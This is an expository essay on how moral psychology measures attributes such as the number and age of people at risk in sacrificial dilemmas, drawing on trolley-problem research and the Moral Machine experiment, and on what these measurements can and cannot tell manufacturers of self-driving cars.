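# Measuring moral attributes across dilemmas, and whether the results can guide machine decisions

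## How dilemma experiments measure moral preferences

In dilemma experiments, a method of moral psychology, researchers describe a situation in which every option harms someone and ask people which option to take. They infer from the answers how much features such as the number and ages of the people at risk matter to the respondents. Psychologists have used such scenarios heavily since about 2000. Car manufacturers and policymakers have also taken an interest, because a self-driving car may one day have to distribute harm in a crash it cannot avoid, and somebody has to decide beforehand how it should do so.

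### The trolley case

The best-known of these scenarios comes from a work of moral philosophy, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the driver enters will die. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one man. She compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent person. In both cases one person dies instead of five, but the judge's act appals most people.

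Psychologists call a scenario of this kind a sacrificial dilemma because the agent can save some people only by an act that harms others. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, sharpened Foot's contrast between the trolley driver and a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy young man for his organs. Thomson ran no survey, but she reported that everyone to whom she put the cases said the driver may turn the trolley and the surgeon may not operate. Both acts would save a net four lives, yet people apparently think this is enough to justify only the first. A researcher who measures how much numbers matter in one kind of story therefore cannot assume that the result holds in another.

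Foot and Thomson wrote these stories to support philosophical arguments, and psychologists later used them in experiments. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted at least 136 behavioural science papers since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported original studies. Philosophers can use a story just to show what a principle implies, but psychologists need to learn something from it about how people judge in other situations.

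### From a story to a measurement

Suppose a team wants to know how people weigh the number of potential victims against their ages, to advise a manufacturer on how its vehicle should behave. The team might begin with a single choice in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car will kill three elderly pedestrians if it stays on course, or one child if it swerves.

Number and age are attributes, which are features of the dilemma that the experimenter varies. The possible values of an attribute are its levels, here "child" and "elderly" for age, and one and three for number. Before running the experiment, the team also needs an operationalisation of each attribute, which is a concrete rule for what participants see and what researchers count. Age could be shown by a drawing of a person with a walking stick or by the words "aged 75". Number could mean how many people die under an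 option, how many survive, or the difference between the two. All of these choices are defensible, so readers can't tell which one the researchers used if the report states only "we varied the number of people".

The team must also decide how participants may answer. In a forced choice, they have to pick one option and cannot call the two equal. This format is simple and resembles a real decision, in which the car will do one thing or the other, but it hides some opinions. Thomson thinks the philosopher John Taurek might well have said that the right thing to do at the junction is to flip a coin. In a forced choice, he would have to pick a side, and his answer would look exactly like a preference. Researchers who want to know how strongly somebody holds a view can add a rating scale, though ratings have their own problems.

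Suppose a participant keeps the car on course, and the three elderly people die. She may think a child's life should come first, or she may object to making a car swerve into somebody who was not in its path, in which case she would have given the same answer with the ages reversed. Answers to this pair alone cannot separate the two explanations, however many participants give them.

The usual remedy is a conjoint experiment, which varies several attributes at random and estimates the effect of each on people's choices. Marketing researchers developed the technique in the 1970s to find out which product features buyers care about. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) set out its statistical basis for political science. In one of the paper's experiments, 311 Americans each saw six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates and chose one candidate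 from each pair. Each candidate had eight attributes, including religion, income, age and military service, and a computer chose the value of each at random.

For each question, software randomly sets how many people stand on each side, how old they are, and which group is in the car's path. Across thousands of questions, children are in the path about as often as out of it, and in large groups about as often as in small ones. If participants still spare children more often than elderly people, neither the swerve nor the size of the group can be the reason. Researchers usually summarize such data with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability that people choose an option (here, spare a group) when one of its attributes moves from one level to another, averaged over the other attributes.

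Random assignment can separate the effects of attributes only if the researchers vary them separately. Hainmueller and colleagues discuss an earlier study of attitudes to immigration in which the researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so nobody could tell which change had affected responses. An "elderly" pedestrian presents the same problem, because participants may see someone with fewer years left to live, someone frail, or someone who reminds them of a grandparent. The experiment yields one estimate for all these associations together, which the researcher then labels "age".

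Researchers could avoid bundling attributes by changing a single word in an otherwise identical question. This isolates the effect of one attribute at a time, but Hainmueller and colleagues point out that people who attend to a single feature may judge differently from people who have several to consider. They also think conjoint designs may draw franker answers, because respondents can give several reasons for choosing between options that differ in many ways. This seems an advantage for researchers asking whether people value an old person's life less.

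### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that applied this kind of design to self-driving cars, on a larger scale than an ordinary survey could reach. Its makers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, opened it in June 2016 and described it as a "serious game". *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

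Each dilemma involved two groups of one to five characters and had two possible outcomes, which differed in which group the car spared and which it killed. The characters, shown as icons, included adults, children, a baby in a stroller, a dog and a cat. The visitor saw pictures of both outcomes below the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on one of them, with no way to abstain within a dilemma.

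The dilemmas came in sessions of 13 and covered nine attributes. Six describe the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. For each session, an algorithm generated two dilemmas for each of the six character attributes and one completely random dilemma. It varied the three situational attributes at random throughout.

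The example dilemma in Awad and colleagues' paper shows why they needed so many answers. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly pedestrians, two men and a woman, who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Somebody who keeps the car on course may be favouring the younger group, punishing the jaywalkers or protecting the passengers, or may think that a car should never swerve. Researchers can distinguish these motives only by comparing answers across many other dilemmas.

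Across the whole dataset, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. These results seem to be almost what the team wants to know, but how far the team can rely on them depends on how good the measurement is, which researchers judge by several standards.

### Reliability and validity

A moral survey is reliable if people answer the same question the same way each time when nothing relevant has changed. Most surveys ask each person only once, so they can't check this. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested it by asking the same participants, in ten sessions over two weeks, which patient should receive the only available kidney. Only the order of presentation varied, and the researchers counted how often people gave different answers to the same question.

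A changed answer is not necessarily an error, because people sometimes reconsider. But Rehren (2020), who compared judgements about sacrificial dilemmas with answers to two moral questionnaires, found that reasons could not easily explain the changes. If so, the results of a single survey partly reflect chance or respondents' mood that day.

The Moral Machine provides little evidence on whether a person would judge the same dilemma the same way twice. Its algorithm drew most dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly any visitor would have seen the same one again. Awad and colleagues confirmed that their average effects stayed much the same regardless of the order of the scenarios, but stable averages don't show whether individual visitors would have repeated their choices.

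Reliable answers may still lack construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what researchers say it captures. Many psychologists have taken a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as a sign of utilitarian thinking, the view that one should bring about the best outcome for everybody. But according to a contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, studies then found that people with antisocial traits such as psychopathy were especially willing to accept the sacrifice. Either these people care unusually deeply about the welfare of the many, or the dilemmas were measuring something else, such as indifference to killing.

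One reply is that a choice that produces the best outcome is consistent with utilitarian philosophy whatever the motive, so the dilemma has still measured the choice correctly. This reply is enough for a researcher who claims to measure choices, but not for one who claims to measure concern for other people. The team should therefore decide which of the two it means by "how people weigh number" before collecting data.

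External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the experiment, for other people, situations or decision-makers. Bauman and colleagues doubt that trolley problems have much external validity. They surveyed undergraduates about two versions of the case. In one, a bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley, and in the other, he can stop it only by pushing a fat man off a footbridge. The switch case made 33% of the students laugh at least a little, and the footbridge case made 63% laugh, although the students thought pushing the man was more wrong. Bauman and colleagues argue that people who are laughing are at least partly disengaged from the moral question. The survey does not show that more serious students would have chosen differently. Bauman and colleagues want researchers to stop relying exclusively on sacrificial dilemmas, without abandoning them.

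The certainty of the outcomes is at least as serious a problem for a vehicle. Foot noted in 1967 that in real life the man on the track would hardly ever be certain to die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. Half a century later, visitors to the Moral Machine still knew exactly who would die and who those people were. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

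Respondents from countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give answers closer to those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49). This finding, cited in defence of the platform's external validity, is decent evidence that the answers reflect something outside the game, but much weaker evidence about what the same people would accept on a real road.

### Three claims from one dataset

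People may use the same set of choices to support claims about how respondents answer these questions, how much one attribute matters to respondents relative to another, and what a machine should do. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and much confusion comes from moving between them without that evidence.

A claim about how people answered needs an accurate record of the answers and an honest description of who gave them. The Moral Machine's visitors were self-selected, and those who filled in its optional survey were mostly men, mostly college-educated and mostly in their twenties or thirties. "People spare the larger group" therefore means that these people did so when asked in this way. *Moral preference reversals* (2024), a paper on sacrificial dilemmas, supports the view that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot to fit the task. If that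 is right, even a modest claim about people's answers should include the question they were asked.

A claim about weights requires all of this and a common measure. In the Moral Machine, the larger group could have one to four more characters than the smaller, while the age comparison set the young against the elderly. Whether number matters more than age may therefore depend on whether the team means one extra person or four. The platform also examined number and age mostly in separate dilemmas, so the team would probably have to build its own dilemma to compare saving three old people directly with saving one child.

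A claim about how a machine should act also needs some assurance that the answers carry over to real traffic, where a car may not know a pedestrian's age. It also needs a moral argument for doing what most respondents prefer. Awad and colleagues do not claim that their data provide this argument, and they write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, even on sparing children. In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already stated that rules for automated cars should prohibit any distinction between people by age.

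## Defining the number of people affected

The team advising the car manufacturer wants to know how much people care about the number of victims. Before writing any scenarios, the team has to decide whom to count, which harms to include, and how to combine the head counts on the two sides into one measure. Two teams that make these decisions differently may report conflicting weights for "number" even if their participants think alike.

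### Whom to count

A count needs a rule for who is in it. Written out, the count is

N = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is 1 if the rule includes that individual and 0 if it does not. Most adults are easy cases. A pregnant woman might be one victim or two, and a dog might be one or none.

The Moral Machine counted characters. Awad and colleagues used 20 kinds, 18 of them human, and each character counted as one. A man with a cat therefore counted as two, the same as a man with a child, and a pregnant woman counted as one. Visitors did not value the characters equally. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a lone cat than a lone adult.

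It is better to give each person or animal a weight of either 0 or 1, and to tell readers which weight each one received. If a cat had a weight of 0.2, for example, the measure of number would include a judgement about species, which is a separate attribute with its own estimate.

### Which harms to count

The Moral Machine counted only deaths. The site had icons for injury and for an unknown outcome, but they appeared only in a separate mode where visitors designed their own scenarios. A team that wants to include injuries has to either report them as a second count or decide how many injuries equal one death, and participants may not agree with that number.

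Even deaths need a point of comparison. Suppose a flood traps six people in a cave, and killing one of them would let the other five escape. If nobody acts, all six drown. The act kills one person, but he would have died anyway, so nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. If "number harmed" means the people the act kills, the answer is one. If it means

extra deaths = people who die if the agent acts and would have lived if the agent had not

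the answer is zero. Most people would probably find this killing easier to accept than the killing of a bystander who was in no danger, and a study that mixes the two kinds of case under the label "one killed, five saved" will misjudge how much the five matter.

### From two counts to one measure

Let K be the number of people an act kills and S the number it saves. Researchers can then describe the numbers in a dilemma in at least five ways:

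- Count: K or S, taken alone.
- Difference: D = S − K, the net number of lives saved.
- Ratio: R = S / K. The kill-save ratio is the same information the other way up, so a kill-save ratio of 1 to 5 means that R is 5.
- Share: S / T, where T is the total number of people at risk.
- Expected number: the sum of each person's probability of dying (or of being saved), which for n people who face the same probability p is n × p.

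These measures can rank the same dilemmas differently. In the four pairs below, the act kills the smaller group and saves the larger, and nobody else is at risk.

| Killed v saved | Difference | Ratio | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 v 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 1 v 5 | 4 | 5 | 83% |
| 10 v 15 | 5 | 1.5 | 60% |

If the measure is the difference between the two numbers, the case for acting is strongest in 10 v 15, with 1 v 5 just behind and 1 v 2 and 4 v 5 tied for last. If it is the ratio, 1 v 5 is well ahead, followed by 1 v 2, 10 v 15 and then 4 v 5. If it is the number of people saved, 10 v 15 comes first, 4 v 5 and 1 v 5 tie for second, and 1 v 2 comes last.

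The choice between difference and ratio doesn't matter if the only question is which group is larger, because the difference is above zero exactly when the ratio is above one. The two measures can lead to different decisions when the number of people is weighed against something else, such as a reluctance to make the car swerve into people who were not in its path. A car that swerves only if it saves at least twice as many people as it kills would swerve for 1 v 2 but not for 10 v 15. A car that swerves only for a net gain of at least two lives would do the opposite.

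Share and ratio produce the same order in the table. They always do when everyone at risk belongs to one of the two groups, because the share saved is then R / (R + 1). The two orders can differ when other people are also in danger. Suppose an act kills one person to save five passengers from a burning ferry, and another 495 passengers cannot be saved. The ratio is still 5, but the act saves only about 1% of those at risk, and some people may feel that it barely helps.

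When nobody knows who will die, the number of people affected can be given as an expected number. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous vehicle that can avoid a school bus by moving left, with a low probability of hitting a tandem bicycle, or right, with a high probability of hitting a pedestrian. If the chance of killing both cyclists is 40% and the chance of killing the pedestrian is 80%, the expected number of deaths is 0.8 either way. Whether people regard the two options as equally bad is an empirical question.

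### How the Moral Machine varied number

For each of its number dilemmas, the Moral Machine's algorithm drew one to four characters and put the same group on both sides. It then drew one or more extra characters and added them all to one side, which could have at most five characters in total. This allows ten pairings: 1 v 2, 1 v 3, 1 v 4, 1 v 5, 2 v 3, 2 v 4, 2 v 5, 3 v 4, 3 v 5 and 4 v 5.

Matching the groups was a good idea. The larger group contains everyone in the smaller one, so a visitor cannot be sparing the smaller group because its members are younger or fitter. She must be responding to the situation (the swerve, the traffic signal, who is in the car) or to the additional people in the larger group.

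The extras are a weakness because the algorithm drew them from all 20 characters. If each was equally likely, one extra in ten was a dog or a cat. The matched groups could also contain pets, and the rules even allow a dilemma in which the choice is to save either a cat or both a cat and a dog. Awad and colleagues call this attribute "Utilitarianism" in their supplement and "sparing more characters" in their results. The second name is more accurate, but shortening it to "sparing more people" would be wrong. Since the data are public, an analyst who wants to estimate the effect of the number of people can start by dropping every dilemma with an animal in it.

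In this design, the ratio between the two groups also rises with the difference in their size. Four extras can occur only as 1 v 5, the highest ratio on the site, while a single extra is often added to a large group, which makes the ratio low. If the algorithm gave every permitted value the same chance, the average ratio was about 1.4 with one extra, 2.1 with two, 3.1 with three and 5 with four. A preference for the larger group that grows with the number of extras would therefore be equally consistent with the public caring about net lives or about proportions.

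Researchers with the raw data can partly separate the effect of the difference in group size from the effect of the ratio. The pairings 1 v 2, 2 v 3, 3 v 4 and 4 v 5 all have a difference of one, but their ratios fall from 2 to 1.25. The pairings 1 v 2 and 2 v 4 have the same ratio, but their differences are one and two. Researchers cannot tell from these data how people treat a difference of four at a lower ratio, as in 10 v 14, because no group exceeded five.

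The published counts of number dilemmas also don't match the sampling procedure in the supplement. If the algorithm gave every permitted value the same chance, that procedure implies that about 52% of these dilemmas had one extra character, 27% had two, 15% had three and 6% had four. Awad and colleagues report almost equal numbers in the paper itself, at 1.52 million dilemmas each for one, two and three extra characters and 1.53 million for four. The total of 6.09 million is about right, since two number dilemmas in every session of 13 would yield that many from 39.61 million decisions. But under the supplement's procedure, about 3.2 million should have had one extra character and only about 0.4 million should have had four. The discrepancy is harder to understand because Awad and colleagues also say that the shares of subgroups in their data almost match the design. Anyone who relies on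 an average over the four levels should first count the dilemmas at each level.

### Ratio or difference

The Moral Machine also differs from the sacrificial dilemmas that psychologists usually use to study numbers, because visitors could often save the larger group by leaving the car alone. In a sacrificial dilemma, doing nothing never saves the larger group. Ryazanov and colleagues asked which measure of number governs people's judgements in these harder dilemmas. They point out that some earlier research, including a study by Tassy and colleagues, had varied numbers only in choices about which of two groups to rescue.

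In their first study, they analysed the answers of 110 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about Harry, who can save a group of people from a terrorist attack, but only through a plan that kills others. Participants rated whether Harry should go ahead on a scale from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

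The average rating was −2.23 when the plan killed 99 people to save 100, 0.11 when it killed one to save two, and 2.20 when it killed one to save 100. The ratio of people saved to people killed can explain why participants rated the first two plans so far apart, since it is 1.01 for the first and 2 for the second. The difference between the numbers saved and killed cannot explain it, because it is one in both plans.

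This comparison alone does not show that participants considered proportion. One plan kills 99 people and the other kills one, so participants may have objected only to the larger number of killings. The second study addresses this by keeping the ratio of people saved to people killed at two while increasing both numbers. Each of its 135 participants judged a plan that killed one person to save two, ten to save 20, or 100 to save 200. The averages were −0.16, 0.00 and 0.27, and the differences were not statistically significant.

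Another 129 people read a more detailed story in which a missile, fired by accident, is heading for a house. Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket whose explosion will kill people standing in a field. The averages for the same three pairs were 2.00, 2.30 and 1.85. Multiplying the killings or the net lives saved by a hundred seems to have had little effect on participants' responses. Ryazanov and colleagues admit that samples of this size could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so they may have missed a small effect of the difference.

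There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Suppose a woman considers each death she causes twice as bad as each death she fails to prevent. She will act when

S − 2K > 0

which is the same condition as S / K > 2. Her yes-or-no answers would look exactly like those of somebody with a threshold at a ratio of two, although she is weighing a difference. Ratings of confidence can help here. If people in the missile story gave each killing a weight of 1.5, the balance in favour of acting would be 0.5 for 1 v 2 and 50 for 100 v 200, and one would expect confidence to rise steeply. It stayed flat, at around 2 on a scale that goes up to 5. I​n that story at least, ratio describes the answers better than a weighted difference does.

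*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, a chapter by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues in the same research group, suggests that participants who follow the ratio may be judging rationally. Trading 100 lives for 200 seems equivalent to making 100 separate trades of one life for two, and repeating a trade should not change whether it is right or wrong.

This is a reasonable argument about whether an act is permissible, but it does not carry over to priorities. An official with a single rocket might have to choose between two emergencies. Using the rocket would kill one person to save two in the first, and kill 100 to save 200 in the second. The official has an obvious reason to care that the second use leaves 100 more people alive and the first only one. A study may therefore find that the ratio of people saved to people killed determines whether an act is permissible, while the difference determines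 which emergency takes priority, so researchers need to state which question they asked.

### Thresholds

Ryazanov and colleagues use these results to argue about what kind of moral theory people implicitly hold. According to consequentialism, an act is permissible if and only if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative, so killing 99 people to save 100 is permissible, other things being equal. An absolutist deontologist thinks killing an innocent person is wrong however many others it would save. Threshold deontology falls between these two views and holds that killing is wrong unless the good it does passes a certain level. Philosophers who defend it have usually had catastrophes in mind, such as the destruction of a city.

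Ryazanov and colleagues think that ordinary people also have thresholds, and that these are much lower. When they sorted the answers in the first study into "should act" and "should not act", 27% of participants favoured killing 99 to save 100, 48% favoured killing one to save two, and 80% favoured killing one to save 100. The researchers assigned participants to the plans at random, so if the public consisted only of consequentialists, who would accept all three plans, and absolutists, who would reject all three, the percentage in favour would be about the same for each plan.

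That reasoning seems sound, although each group had fewer than about 30 people, so the percentages are rough. The inference from "many people's answers depend on the ratio" to "people hold a principle with a threshold" is weaker. Each participant judged only one plan, so the data do not show any individual's threshold. Cohen and Ahn's rival theory, subjective utilitarianism, holds that people choose the option with the most personal value to them. It could also fit a gradual shift as more lives are at stake. Ryazanov and colleagues accept that they cannot fully compare the two theories. They describe the judgements as consistent with threshold deontology but do not claim that the principle causes those judgements.

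A consequentialist might reply that killings are worse than other deaths. Nelkin and colleagues answer that the people Harry could save would otherwise be killed too, by terrorists, so this view should still favour one killing over two. Their answer works against someone who thinks killings are equally bad whoever commits them, but not against the many people who would mind killing someone themselves more than they would mind someone else doing it.

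Any threshold must also vary considerably between stories. About half the participants supported killing one person to save two in the terrorism story, compared with 80% in the missile story. In a later study using the missile story, 64% were willing to kill four people to save five. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the difference between the stories to the amount of detail, since other studies have found that people are more willing to act in concrete scenarios. But the stories also differ in structure. Harry's plan requires the bystander's death, whereas Bob's rocket would work just as well if the field were empty. Many philosophers consider it harder to justify killing somebody as a means than as a side effect, so either the detail or the structure might explain the result. This means there is no single "exchange rate" between lives taken and lives saved for the car manufacturer's team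 to find.

Numbers may also affect how people reach their answers. Many psychologists accept a dual-process theory of moral judgement, in which a quick emotional reaction opposes killing and slower, effortful reasoning favours saving more people. If so, anything that interferes with reasoning should reduce support for sacrificing some people to save more. Bonnefon and Trémolière (2014), in *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, tested this using dilemmas with different kill-save ratios. In one experiment, participants answered under high or low cognitive load (the demand on their mental resources). In two others, they answered under time pressure or at their own pace. With an efficient ratio, such as one person killed to save 500, more participants accepted the sacrifice, and load and time pressure no longer made a difference.

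This suggests that some conclusions about "utilitarian reasoning" drawn from 1 v 5 dilemmas apply only to those dilemmas. Nelkin and colleagues mention a compatible result by Rosas and colleagues, who found that people answered fastest when the case for acting was very strong or very weak, and more slowly in between, where the considerations conflict most.

However, the experiments with the 500 have a flaw. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that in some of the scenarios, as in the flooded cave, everyone would have died if nobody acted, including the person the participant had to sacrifice. The sacrifice brings that person's death forward but causes no extra deaths, so a ratio of 1 to 500 understates the case for acting. The experiments still show that increasing the number saved matters, but their results may not transfer to dilemmas in which the victim would otherwise have lived.

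### When the outcome is uncertain

A team that works with real vehicles will want to replace certain deaths with probabilities. The obvious way to adapt the ratio is to put expected numbers into it:

expected ratio = (S × probability of saving them) / (K × probability of killing them)

Ryazanov and colleagues tested whether this is enough. In their third study, 616 participants judged versions of the missile story with an expected ratio of 5, 2 or 1.25. At a ratio of 5, the rocket would save five people and, depending on the version, would kill one person for certain, have a 10% chance of killing ten, have a 1% chance of killing 100, and so on. The expected number of deaths was always one.

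The share of participants in favour of firing was 88% at an expected ratio of 5, 74% at 2 and 72% at 1.25. The last two figures did not differ reliably. Changing how the expected harm was divided between probability and number of people made no detectable difference. People were about as willing to impose a 1% risk of death on 100 bystanders as to kill one bystander outright, so the expected number of deaths looked like a good measure of harm.

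The expected number of people saved was a poor measure of benefit. In the fourth study, with 603 participants, the rocket was certain to kill, but the missile's chance of hitting anyone varied. When five people would certainly die without the rocket, 72% of participants were willing to kill four to save them. When the missile had a 1% chance of killing 500 people, only 27% were willing, although the expected number saved was again five. It was sensible to hesitate, because the missile would most likely have missed, and the four would have died without saving anyone.

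Expected numbers also fail to predict people's ratings when the harm is an added risk to bystanders who are already in danger. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, described a plan that would save two people for certain but raise the risk of death for a group of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. The expected number of added deaths was always one (4 × 0.25), and only the starting risk varied. Among the 1,019 participants in that study, those who read that the risk would rise from 0% to 25% gave an average rating of 1.55. The average was 1.19 for a rise from 25% to 50%, 0.89 from 50% to 75%, and −0.55 from 75% to 100%. When the plan instead killed one person to reduce the risk to a group of eight by 25 points, the starting risk had no reliable effect.

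A follow-up with 329 people checked whether participants had ignored the starting risk by asking them to recall both it and the final risk. The 235 who recalled both correctly answered in much the same way as the whole sample. They objected far more to plans that left the bystanders with a 100% risk than to plans that left them with a 50% risk. Whether the plan had added 25 or 50 percentage points made no reliable difference, even though adding 50 points causes twice as many expected deaths as adding 25.

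The preference is strong enough to override large differences in expected harm. In part of a third experiment, about 100 participants chose between a plan that raised one group's risk of death from 0% to 95% and a plan that raised another group's from 95% to 100%. With four people in each group, the first plan adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2. On average, participants did not clearly prefer either plan. Earlier, each participant had rated only one of the plans, and the rise from 95% to 100% got much higher ratings. Comparing the plans directly therefore moved people's judgments further from the expected number of deaths.

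Some of this may reflect how harmful an act feels. In another study, participants rated the rise from 75% to 100% as more harmful to the bystanders than the rise from 0% to 25%, and these ratings accounted for part of the difference in their moral judgements. Both rises cause the same number of extra deaths on average, so a manufacturer concerned with total deaths would treat them alike, but someone who wants to leave every person at least a chance of survival would consider the rise to 100% worse.

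People may also show a concern when they compare two options directly that they don't show when they judge each one separately. Nelkin and colleagues describe an experiment with two rockets, either of which would save two people. One would certainly kill a bystander, and the other had a 25% chance of killing four. Participants who judged a single rocket gave nearly the same rating whichever they saw. Those who chose between the two favoured the one that spread the risk over four people. The expected number of deaths cannot represent this preference, because it is one for both rockets. The preference matters for a car, whose software will often have to choose between several ways of imposing risk.

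### Large numbers

People may also not take in large numbers at all. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on psychic numbing, the tendency to respond more to the suffering of one person than of many, and to grow less sensitive as the number of victims increases. To check whether a stronger response to a single victim explained their 2021 results for plans that save lives, they repeated several conditions with two bystanders and a group of 16. The starting risk still had no effect. This makes the single-victim explanation unlikely, but a group of 16 is too small to show much about how people respond to large numbers.

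Numbing could in fact produce what looks like reasoning by ratio. Suppose the felt badness of a loss grows with the logarithm of the number who die, so that going from ten deaths to 100 feels like the same increase as going from one to ten. Then the felt advantage of acting is

log S − log K = log (S / K)

which depends on nothing but the ratio. A person like this would judge 1 v 2, 10 v 20 and 100 v 200 identically, and so would somebody who had thought about it and concluded that proportion is what counts. The averages from 2023 fit both. The distinction matters if anyone wants to build the result into a machine, since people may stand by a principle on reflection and be embarrassed by a failure to notice 99 additional net lives.

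Asking people to choose between the emergencies with 1 v 2 and 100 v 200 would be a useful test. People who use the ratio only to decide whether killing is permissible could still prefer to save the larger group, whereas people who are numb to the numbers would have little reason to. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in the 2021 paper. About half of the 172 participants chose between killing one bystander to cut a group's risk of death from 100% to 25% and killing one to cut another group's risk from 25% to 0%. Each group had eight people, so the first plan would save six lives on average and the second would save two, yet participants showed no clear preference. This is a striking insensitivity to the number of lives, but it isn't clean evidence of numbing, because only the second plan made a whole group safe and some participants may have valued that.

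How researchers describe the victims may also matter. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, a study by Costa-Lopes, Mata and Mendonça found that participants distinguished between cases with different numbers of victims when given identifying information about the victims. Studies that present victims as icons, digits or named people may therefore not be measuring the same effect of number.

### What a study should state about number

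A report of an experiment that varies the number of people affected should define who counts as affected, which harms are included, and whether the people an act kills would have died anyway. It should list the pairs of numbers participants saw and how often each pair appeared, because readers can calculate differences, ratios and shares from the pairs but can't recover the pairs from an average. If outcomes are uncertain, readers need each group's risk before and after the act, as well as the expected number of deaths. They also need to know whether saving more people required killing someone, and whether participants judged one option at a time or chose between two.

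In the Moral Machine's number dilemmas, the smaller group had one to four characters, and the larger group had the same characters plus one to four more, up to a total of five. The larger group was therefore 1.25 to 5 times the size of the smaller one. The additional characters could be of any type, including pets. Everyone in the group that the car did not spare was certain to die. Saving the larger group required the car to swerve in only some of the dilemmas.

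The manufacturer's dilemma with three elderly pedestrians and one child has a difference of two and a ratio of three, so the team cannot tell from participants' answers whether they cared about the difference or the ratio. The team could add dilemmas with 10 v 12 people, which has the same difference as 1 v 3, and with 10 v 30, which has the same ratio. If participants treat 1 v 3 like 10 v 30 and unlike 10 v 12, the team should report the number of people affected as a ratio.

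## Keeping an attribute's meaning the same across scenarios

The team's new dilemmas compare 10 people with 12 and 10 with 30. For the results to show how number matters, "ten people" must mean the same thing in every dilemma. If the ten are road workers in one and trespassers in another, participants may respond to blame as well as number, and the analyst will report both under the label "number affected".

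### From a collection of stories to a standard set

Most psychologists who study sacrificial dilemmas have used stories that Joshua Greene and colleagues wrote for a brain-imaging study in 2001. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) points out that nobody had validated these stories and that earlier sets mixed killing with other wrongs, such as lying and stealing. "Moral violation" therefore meant different things in different stories. The mixture could also change how people judged each story, because a theft may seem less serious to someone who has just read about a killing.

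Christensen and colleagues took dilemmas from Greene's set and a later revision of it, and standardised them as follows:

1. They kept only dilemmas in which the participant can kill somebody to save a larger number of people. They also dropped a story that required unlikely acrobatics, which left 23 stories with two versions each.
2. They cut the longest text from 254 words to 169 and gave the two versions of each story almost the same first three sentences.
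3. They removed clues about the victim's character. In one older story, the participant could save a city by pushing a foreman into a nuclear reactor's fuel rods, but the text hinted that his plant had neglected safety. Participants may have found him easier to sacrifice than a blameless stranger.
4. They deleted a promise in two stories that nobody would ever find out, which could have turned a question about morality into one about punishment.
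5. They used both "kill" and "save" in the description and neither in the question, since earlier work had found that "kill" pushes people towards doing nothing and "save" towards acting. The question always mentioned both the cost and the benefit.
6. They classified every dilemma by four further attributes: whether the participant causes the harm directly, whether her own life is at stake, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the death is a means of saving the others or a side effect.

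The last of these attributes needs a detailed rule. Christensen and colleagues ask what the agent does, why she does it, whether a separate mechanism kills the victim, how the victim dies, and what saves the others. In one story, the agent saves the group by using the victim's body to break through burning debris. In another, she pushes open a hatch to let oxygen into part of a boat, and the falling hatch kills somebody. Christensen and colleagues call the second kind of harm "accidental", which is misleading because the participant knows about the death before she decides.

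They then asked 43 students in Spain whether they would carry out each killing, on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). All four attributes affected the answers. For example, the average was 4.63 when the victim would have died anyway and 4.15 when he would have lived.

The effect of one attribute often depended on another. When only other people stood to benefit, participants were more willing to cause a death as a side effect (4.68) than as a means (3.87). When participants' own lives were at stake, they were slightly more willing to cause a death as a means (4.60) than as a side effect (4.42). A researcher who ignored whose life was at stake would have averaged two opposite effects.

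Some of this may be due to the stories themselves. Four attributes with two levels each make 16 combinations, so the set averages fewer than three dilemmas per combination. One unusual story could therefore shift the result. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not balance the combinations because they relied on existing stories.

### What a band of numbers conceals

Christensen and colleagues also sorted the number of people saved into four bands: 5 to 10, 11 to 50, 100 to 150, and "thousands" or "masses". They did not analyse this number themselves, but they recommend that researchers control for it and suggest using it to find the point at which the benefit outweighs the killing.

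The bands are too coarse for that purpose. Saving 11 people and saving 50 count as the same level, while 10 and 11 fall into different bands. "Thousands" could mean a village or a large city. The lowest band starts at five, but Ryazanov and colleagues found people already divided at smaller numbers, with about half in favour of killing one person to save two.

The same band can also cover different ways of counting the people saved. One question in the set describes an act that would let "you and the five other people" escape a fire. The number saved is six if the participant counts herself and five if she does not, and both numbers fall in the lowest band.

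Even with exact numbers, the researcher would have to rewrite the same story with several different numbers. Otherwise, if the dilemmas about saving thousands involve a nuclear reactor and those about saving five involve a fire, a difference in the answers might be due to the reactor rather than the number of people saved.

### The Moral Machine's rules

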